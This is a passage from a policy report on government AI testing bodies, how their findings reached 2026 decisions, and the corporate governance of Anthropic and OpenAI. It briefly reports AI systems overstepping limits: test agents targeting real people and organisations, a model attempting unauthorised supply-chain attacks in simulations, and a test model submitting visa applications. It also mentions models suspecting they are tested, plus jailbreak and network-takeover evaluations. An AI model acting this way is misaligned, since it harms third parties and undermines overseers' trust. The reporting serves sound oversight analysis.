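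Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, gave a similar figure with less explanation. He told a July hearing that CAISI would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", but FedScoop reports that he also said it wasn't possible to know the exact amount yet.

Pour Demain's figure for Europe covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. Even if all 71 people in the two relevant teams worked only on this, the EU would need to more than double their number by 2030. The contract posts planned for 2027 would close just under half the gap.

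Stein and colleagues studied nine kinds of audit in other industries, mostly in the United States, including airworthiness certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, approval of medical software and audits of companies' annual reports. They rated each on the danger to outsiders, how well people understood the risks, how costly it was to verify a firm's claims, how sensitive the information was and how concentrated the market was. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where these ratings were high, as in aviation and nuclear power. Private auditors did most of the auditing where there were many firms and the potential harm was lower, as with radio devices.

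The paper then scaled each public body's staff to the size of the American generative AI industry, which it put at $25 billion in 2024. If AI proves as critical and as concentrated as nuclear power or aviation, a country like the United States would need hundreds of public employees for auditing alone.

This number depends on how much of the work the government does itself. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests, those that look inside a model or search for ways to misuse it against national security. Accredited private auditors could check a firm's management and most of its security, and run simple question-and-answer tests, with officials overseeing them.

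The sensitive tests are labour-intensive. The paper assumes that examining a model for a single threat could take up to 12 auditors. Testing for cyber, biological and chemical threats could therefore take up to 36 people for one model, and up to 108 if three developers released models at about the same time. A staff of 108 is far more than CAISI could employ on its appropriation, even without counting the people who design the tests or study the results.

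Stein and colleagues also report that more than 70 percent of auditing team members at the US Food and Drug Administration are technical specialists, because the teams assess complicated products directly. Bodies that mostly supervise private auditors can manage with more generalists. A public body for AI would need machine-learning engineers, experts in particular risk areas such as cybersecurity, and social scientists to study how models affect users. Staff running the hardest tests would need security clearances and access to a model's internal workings.

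The authors call their staffing numbers "initial, rough approximations". Their method is weak because it ties the number of auditors to the industry's revenue. Revenue can double in a year without doubling the number of models that need testing, and a small firm can train a dangerous model. The paper also describes how other industries arrange their audits but doesn't measure whether those audits work. If the aviation regulator has too few people, an estimate based on its staffing will also be too low.

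Still, the three estimates are not far apart. IFP's full budget implies about 185 people, Pour Demain wants at least 160, and Stein and colleagues say hundreds. The estimates are rough, and some of their authors want a larger government role, but the present teams would be big enough only if all three estimates were far too high. This is clearest for CAISI, whose budget is smaller than even IFP's limited version.

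### Pay

IFP assumed that every employee would earn $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplied this by 1.8 to get its figure of $350,000 per employee, which also covers benefits, buildings and other costs. The multiplier is in line with NIST's own ratio of running costs to salaries. The assumed salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, whom CAISI would have to hire under special rules that allow pay above the normal cap.

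This pay is high by the standards of older industries. Stein and colleagues give $122,000 as the salary of a cybersecurity analyst in the nuclear industry. But CAISI has to compete with frontier developers for staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, also blames higher private pay for regulators' difficulty finding specialists.

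If CAISI had to pay salaries twice as high as IFP assumed, and its other costs rose in proportion, $84 million would pay for about 90 people instead of 185.

Some experts will still accept a pay cut for public service or for an unusual view of the whole industry. Transformer reports that many regard CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. UK AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as its interim director.

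Keeping technical staff may be harder than hiring them. CAISI has lost staff, and in April the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher from the director's job after four days. A candidate who is already giving up a lot of money might reasonably hesitate to join an office where that can happen. Higher pay would reduce the financial loss but wouldn't do much about the risk of sudden removal.

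Kratsios prefers to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. This suits a field in which knowledge goes out of date quickly, since each new recruit arrives with recent experience. But the agency also keeps losing people who know how its tests work. Von Knebel warns that temporary arrangements can leave a regulator more dependent on industry unless it retains what its visitors teach it. The EU AI Office could face the same problem with its new contract posts.

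Officials who stay only briefly may also go easy on a future employer. The evidence von Knebel reviews is mixed. Some studies find that firms often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would give an ambitious official a reason to be strict and competent. But other evidence suggests that commissioners who later took jobs in industry became friendlier to it in their last year in office. Banning such moves would remove the temptation but also deter some of the people governments most want to hire.

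### What officials say about their own expertise

Officials' own accounts of their agencies' expertise are often evasive or about something else.

For example, after news about what Mythos could do, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked Virkkunen how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen gave the number of staff, said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, and pointed out that the Office would soon be able to compel developers to provide information and access. This answers the first question but only partly answers the second, because a technical background in cybersecurity is more useful for assessing hacking than for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or would try to evade human control.

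American officials have been more willing to admit a shortage. Kratsios said CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", which is notable from a senior official in an administration that was cutting the rest of NIST. However, agencies and the politicians who oversee them often have a reason to stress weakness when they are asking for money, or strength when they are defending a record, as Virkkunen was.

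Surveys of civil servants would avoid some of this, but many cover a different subject. Von Knebel reports that a majority of public-sector professionals cite a lack of skills as an obstacle to implementing AI, which means using it, for example to answer letters or process benefit claims. A tax office could be excellent at that and have nobody who could tell whether a frontier developer's safety tests were sound, or the reverse. The finding suggests that technical skills are scarce in government generally, but we can infer little from it about the few offices that examine advanced models.

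Events can reveal more than regulators' self-assessments. IFP describes how Washington responded in spring 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos to selected organisations and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The White House hurriedly assembled a task force from several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an improvised meeting. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending America's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos. IFP tells the story to support its case for a bigger CAISI, but the delay in access is still a concrete failure. Extra staff at CAISI would not necessarily have prevented it, because someone also had to arrange for the right agency to get the model.

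IFP adds that too few experts are available to prepare briefings on frontier AI for policymakers, so briefings are rare and tend to be general and sanitised. The White House also has little spare capacity. Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy has 33 authorised positions and a budget of $8 million to advise the president on all of science and technology.

The least certain part of Europe's system is at national level. Under the AI Act, national authorities will have to oversee most AI systems that fall outside the AI Office's remit, including those used in medical devices or hiring. The nearest precedent, the EU's data protection law, is discouraging. Lawfare notes that it also relied on national authorities in 27 countries, and that critics accused some of them of having too few resources and applying the law inconsistently.

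National authorities now have more time to prepare. The EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were not ready. The extra time will help only if governments use it to hire people, and they will be competing with the AI Office, the testing institutes and the developers for many of the same specialists.

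## What government testers have found and whether officials used it

CAISI and UK AISI can both measure what a frontier model can do, sometimes within a week of its release, and CAISI has found that at least one developer presented its own model too favorably. But the US government's own testers seem to have had little influence on its biggest decisions about frontier models in 2026.

### Tests of Chinese models

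Most of CAISI's published evaluations concern Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common "jailbreak" (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the American models.

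CAISI's work on a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is more impressive because it contradicted the developer. DeepSeek reported figures showing V4 roughly level with two-month-old American models. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, close to OpenAI's GPT-5. The testers did not need DeepSeek's permission, because the company publishes its models' weights. They ran V4 on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check their setup.

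V4 did well on public tests and worse on tests it was unlikely to have seen. It scored 90 percent on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, against 91 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones where V4 did well.

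To turn nine benchmarks into one figure, CAISI adapted a method from exam marking called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>).

The testers find the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the results, then convert capability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

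The lag is probably shorter for hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared V4 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models, whose weights are private. Both open-weight models performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. This is compatible with CAISI's eight months, which is an average over five fields, but the British estimate is more useful for an official worried about cyberattacks.

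### A simulated attack on a company

UK AISI built a test called "The Last Ones", in which an AI agent tries to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (word fragments a model reads or writes).

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It also solved 73 percent of a separate set of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the attack.

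In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April | 22 | 3 |
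| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest American models by July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The institutes also asked Kimi K3 to build a working attack from each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

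Kimi K3 was well behind, but its single takeover still matters because Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. A bank would be a harder target, since the simulated network has no defenders and does not penalize an agent for setting off alarms.

Outside tests like these are useful partly because a developer may benefit from making its model sound powerful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating and pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores and its launch caused no catastrophe. UK AISI's results suggest that the advance was real but that another company soon matched it.

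### Whose findings developers credit

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how the firm tested the model and what weaknesses turned up. Transformer compared OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's card for Mythos and its sister model Fable. Both cards list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found.

This fits with UK AISI's larger staff and its interest in breaking safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for generating jailbreaks that work against even the best-defended systems. However, system cards are an imperfect measure, because the developer decides whom to credit and CAISI may have shared findings that nobody can publish. CAISI does test American safeguards. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured how often American models answered sensitive biology questions, though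 only for comparison with the Chinese model.

### What the tests can miss

Both institutes need developers' consent to test unreleased models or versions without safeguards. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, but the models still had their trained tendency to refuse some requests. They may therefore have refused some tasks that they appeared unable to do.

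Short test periods are another problem. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights during the joint test, and the way it hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. They had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. The Decoder notes that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who paid for more computing power might do more with it than the testers saw. A model's failure to complete a hacking task is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

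Some models suspect they are being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave in ordinary use. Evaluations can also create dangers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had targeted real people and organisations on the internet.

### Washington's first response to Mythos

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. British test results were public in April, when the White House assembled its improvised task force, but it is unclear whether the task force received any American results.

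That month the White House also removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. The officials who dismissed him were trying to understand Anthropic's model at the time, and he knew the company from the inside. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, took over.

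In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

### The June order and the halt to publication

President Trump's order of 2 June created an official way for technical findings to reach decision-makers, but it relied on the NSA's classified process and largely left out CAISI. In a letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote that the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency would help develop this process, and that the NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026).

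The NSA's expertise in cybersecurity, which Budd calls "world-class", is a good reason to involve it. But the process covers only hacking, so officials would not learn from it whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order had a much longer review window and that months of infighting preceded the final text.

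On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In a letter dated 26 June, Budd cited that article and wrote that CAISI had reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow publication where possible. He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI had warned businesses away from insecure Chinese models through its work on DeepSeek.

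The halt seems to have been narrower than it sounded. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint work on Kimi K3 followed six days later. NIST also lists new technical guidance and a later page on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. In November, however, ABC News carried an Associated Press story saying the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The ban may have applied only to reports on American models, which would reconcile these accounts. If so, the public may have lost less than the headlines implied. The newest reports on American models in NIST's list are joint tests with Britain from late 2024, before the centre became CAISI. Since then, CAISI's results for American models have appeared mostly as comparisons in its reports on Chinese models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on the test of turning software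 flaws into attacks, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent.

### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) reports that the government banned global access to both models on 12 June. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* differs slightly, reporting that the government limited both models to citizens and that Anthropic then suspended Fable 5.

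Formally, the Commerce Department imposed these restrictions as export controls, but Transformer describes the real process as "a war of influence" among people close to the president. They included the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, apparently had less influence.

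CAISI had relevant evidence in time. It seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence. It cites Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, none of whom worked for CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

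The restrictions may still have been reasonable. Tech Times argues that they failed immediately because GLM-5.2 came out a day later, anyone could download it for free, and it "matched or approached" leading American models at hacking. CAISI's figures contradict the claim that it matched them, since its score on the test of building attacks was well under half of Mythos Preview's. But CAISI finished that assessment on 8 July, nearly four weeks after the restrictions began.

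UK AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months. This supports a milder objection, that restricting an American model might deny its abilities to foreign attackers for only about that long. Whether that delay justifies the restriction is a political question, but officials could have asked their own testers how long the delay was likely to be. Published accounts of the decision do not mention anyone asking.

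### GPT-5.6 and a second departure

The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and Transformer again found that CAISI had only a marginal role in the decision. The approval is puzzling because the June order ruled out mandatory licensing. OpenAI may have chosen to wait after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI did receive UK AISI's findings and listed them in the model's system card.

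By early July officials were negotiating voluntary standards with AI companies. Stan reports that these would cover benchmarks, release timelines, and who could use new models in the United States and abroad. CAISI reportedly expected to play a "crucial" part.

On 20 July, news broke that Fall had resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes no complaint from Fall, and a Commerce Department official said the appointment had been interim from the start, so the resignation may have had little to do with politics. But if the appointment was interim, CAISI had only an interim director during the Mythos and GPT-5.6 decisions. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became CAISI's acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that CAISI still didn't have one.

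### The unpublished review framework

The White House finished its framework for reviewing AI models on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for the framework's release, arguing that secrecy would entrench the biggest companies. Most smaller firms and open-source developers had not seen it.

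This resembles what Stigler would have predicted, although a voluntary framework cannot shut out a newcomer the way a refused licence can. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether technical findings matter, because they can't tell which tests a model must undergo or how bad a result would have to be before anyone asked for a delay.

Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer wanted a stronger government tester.

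### The Super Intelligence Force

In October the president created the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists its members. Clayton leads it, alongside Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles.

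The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its members have powers through their own jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue companies for deceptive practices. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force is concentrating on using existing law.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules at their meeting. They commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, jailbreaks and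 similar problems. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

None of the four leaders runs a testing institute. The NSA's classified measurements can reach them through Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies. It is less clear how CAISI's findings would reach them. That may depend on the informal reporting to a White House office that the Associated Press described in November, citing two former officials.

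### Would a closer link to the White House help?

After the events of April and June, critics have good reason to fear that political staff will soften or bury CAISI's findings. Politicians have also used CAISI's work for their own purposes. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

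There is little sign so far that anyone has altered the findings CAISI does publish. Some of them are awkward for Lutnick's message. V4 cost less to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and publicly known methods of hijacking AI agents never worked on GLM-5.2. The more realistic danger is that reports on Chinese models will be published while those on American models are withheld.

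Those who expect closeness to the president to bring prominence and money also have a point, because CAISI was not influential from a distance. The people who decided on Mythos worked in or near the White House, while CAISI's evaluators worked in a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. A direct link might have gotten the evaluators' results to Wiles or Bessent before the decision.

Most likely, both sides are partly right, and CAISI will gain influence while the public learns less. Because the arrangement is informal, it could also end whenever the president's staff lose interest.

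### Britain and the EU

Britain's institute has close ties to senior government figures and still publishes its work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, on how defenders can use AI. Transformer judges that the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does.

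UK AISI also publishes unfavourable results about American models. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. CAISI has published nothing comparable about an American model since it was renamed in 2025.

It is harder to show that British ministers have acted on the institute's findings. They haven't faced a decision like the one on Mythos, because the leading developers and the export controls are American. Leung's two jobs make it likely that the prime minister's office hears about serious results, but it may not act on them. Britain also depends on foreign companies for access to their models, which an American export order could interrupt.

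The EU was in a weaker position when Mythos Preview appeared, because the Commission could not yet demand access to models. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department responsible for AI.

### What one country's year can show

The American events of 2026 show that a government can have skilled testers, access to the models and a strong desire to act, and still make its main decisions without much help from the testers. The White House acted forcefully on Mythos, but no procedure required anyone to consult CAISI. This differs from the more familiar failure, in which officials receive a warning and do nothing.

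One year is too little evidence to judge how common this is, especially a year in which the administration quarreled with Anthropic, repeatedly changed CAISI's leadership and was dealing with the first models of their kind. Much of the story comes from anonymous officials, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on AI safety. CAISI's classified or private advice may have mattered more than outsiders can see.

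These events also don't prove that listening to CAISI would have produced better decisions. Officials could have learned from its tests roughly how far Mythos was ahead of its rivals, but they would still have had to decide how much risk to accept and which foreigners to trust with the model. A fairer test will come by February, when the Super Intelligence Force has to settle its approach. If it publishes its reasons, outsiders can check whether they rest on any measurements by the government's own evaluators.

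## What company law requires of AI firms' directors

American officials can rarely order a developer to hold back a model, so the firm's executives and, above them, its board of directors usually decide whether to release it. Delaware company law governs the boards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and leaves them a great deal of freedom.

### Duties in an ordinary company

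Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Care means informing themselves properly before they decide, and loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. They owe no such duties to customers or to other people its products might hurt.

Judges enforce these duties lightly because of the business judgment rule, under which they presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that a decision served the company. A shareholder who sues has to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally or never looked at the facts. Otherwise the court will accept almost any decision with a rational business purpose, even one that turned out badly.

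If a board delays a model for six months because the firm's testers are uneasy, and the company loses $1 billion in sales, the directors can answer that a disaster would have brought lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. A judge won't ask whether they struck the right balance. The law therefore doesn't force directors to maximise short-term profit, but it gives the same protection to a board that rushes the model out.

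Directors of an ordinary company cannot openly run it for other people's benefit at the shareholders' expense. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the controlling owners of craigslist had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, because they had justified it as a way to preserve the website's community spirit rather than its value. A board that decides to sell the company for cash must also seek the best price.

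In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis said Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing a price as high as Elon Musk's, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. His claim may be too strong, since Delaware courts have let boards reject generous offers and keep their companies independent, but few boards would want to test this in court.

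Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf (a derivative suit). After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders accused its directors of having no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case go ahead in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million. An AI company's board that never asked for safety reports might face a similar claim. However, insurers paid the Boeing settlement, and the money went to the company. The victims' families could not sue over the directors' duties to shareholders and had to rely on other law, as would someone harmed by an AI model.

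### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Under section 362 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, such a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or founding document. Section 365 requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

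Anthropic's named benefit is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found in the company's documents that the earliest version, from 2021, referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Either wording would fit almost any strategy that the directors sincerely believed in, including holding a model back for humanity's sake or releasing it quickly so that a less careful rival wasn't first.

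The statute sets no weights for the three interests, and its test for directors is very easy to meet. A decision satisfies directors' duties to the company and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is close to the business judgment rule. The main legal change is that directors may now openly sacrifice some profit without having to present the sacrifice as good for shareholders in the long run.

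Section 365 specifies that the public benefit provisions give directors no duty to anyone based on that person's interest in the benefit, or on any interest that the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's stated beneficiary is humanity, but a member of the public cannot sue its directors for neglecting humanity's interests.

A director who loses a lawsuit may still owe no damages. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. If the director had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance the three interests counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Deterrence in Becker's formula depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, and the personal penalty here is often zero. A court could still order the board to change course.

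Under section 366, the company must send shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, factual information on the results, and an assessment of success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

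### Who could sue Anthropic's directors

Under Section 367, shareholders can bring a case about the balance of interests only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 percent.

Listing made a large difference at Anthropic. Its shares closed near $97 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Two percent of that is $35 billion. The alternative threshold of $2 million is about 20,600 shares, or less than 1/800,000 of the company.

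Even a co-founder could not have met the 2 percent test alone. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, so each co-founder holds only about 1.4 percent. A pension fund or a well-funded campaign group could now buy enough shares to sue.

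The limit applies only to suits to enforce the balance. Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for derivative suits against an ordinary company's directors, according to an open casebook on H2O. In that respect, it is harder to sue over the public mission than over a conventional breach of duty.

The shareholders who can sue are also an odd choice to protect the public, because winning a case on its behalf might reduce the value of their own shares. They could also use section 367 to argue that the board was giving too little weight to profit. In either case, they would have to overcome the test in section 365, which is lenient towards directors.

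### Anthropic's trust before the share offering

In addition to adopting benefit status, Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect an increasing number of directors over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's legal designers.

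By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had chosen each director in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president, and investors with preferred shares had elected one more. The trust had chosen three, and its fourth seat had been empty since a resignation in May. The six sitting directors were therefore split evenly between those chosen by the trust and those elected by shareholders, and the chief executive had a casting vote in most ties. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the empty seat.

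Outsiders also could not tell how secure the trust was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under terms Anthropic had not published. When loops examined the certificate of incorporation, it gave them no such power, so any way of dismantling the trust was probably in the trust agreement. That agreement was still private in early October, as was a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust could appoint.

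### What changed with the offering

After the offering, the trust can still generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. The offering gave the founders control of nearly everything else that shareholders decide. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

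Anyone can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, but according to the filing their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights and almost no votes. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters.

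The founders' control does not depend on their wealth, because the Class F share carries no economic rights and new stock cannot dilute it. If most of them cannot agree on how to cast its votes, the votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share ceases to exist once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Anthropic justifies this arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's repost of a Reuters story, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026).

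Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the offering probably reduced the danger that worried early critics, that investors would push the trust aside for the sake of returns. The trust now depends more on the restraint of the people it is supposed to watch.

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, while *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, it has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both could be true if the trust acts through its directors. Before the offering, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This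 notice would give those directors time to object.

It is less clear who would make the final decision on a dangerous release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found no plain answer in the prospectus, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board.

The choice of trustees therefore matters a lot. Anthropic's founders helped pick the first ones, and trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms. In October the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are distinguished and seem independent of the AI industry, but none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than a safety body. It might be good at spotting a chief executive who hides things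 from the board, but less good at judging whether a test for biological weapons was rigorous.

### OpenAI and the two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, which later gave public officials authority over it that they don't have over Anthropic. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in California.

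OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from both attorneys general, it agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of a new public benefit corporation. Kathy Jennings of Delaware spent about a year on the review and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank for it. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

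The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, but its special shares give it the sole power to appoint directors, as well as a power to remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) does not describe the removal power as "sole", so it doesn't rule out other ways of removing a director. The foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to its mission and its public beneficiaries, whereas Anthropic's directors owe no such duties to the public.

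The conditions on safety and security go well beyond the Delaware statute. On these issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot join the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers. One gap is that somebody has to decide what counts as a safety issue, and a board under pressure might describe a rushed launch as a commercial matter.

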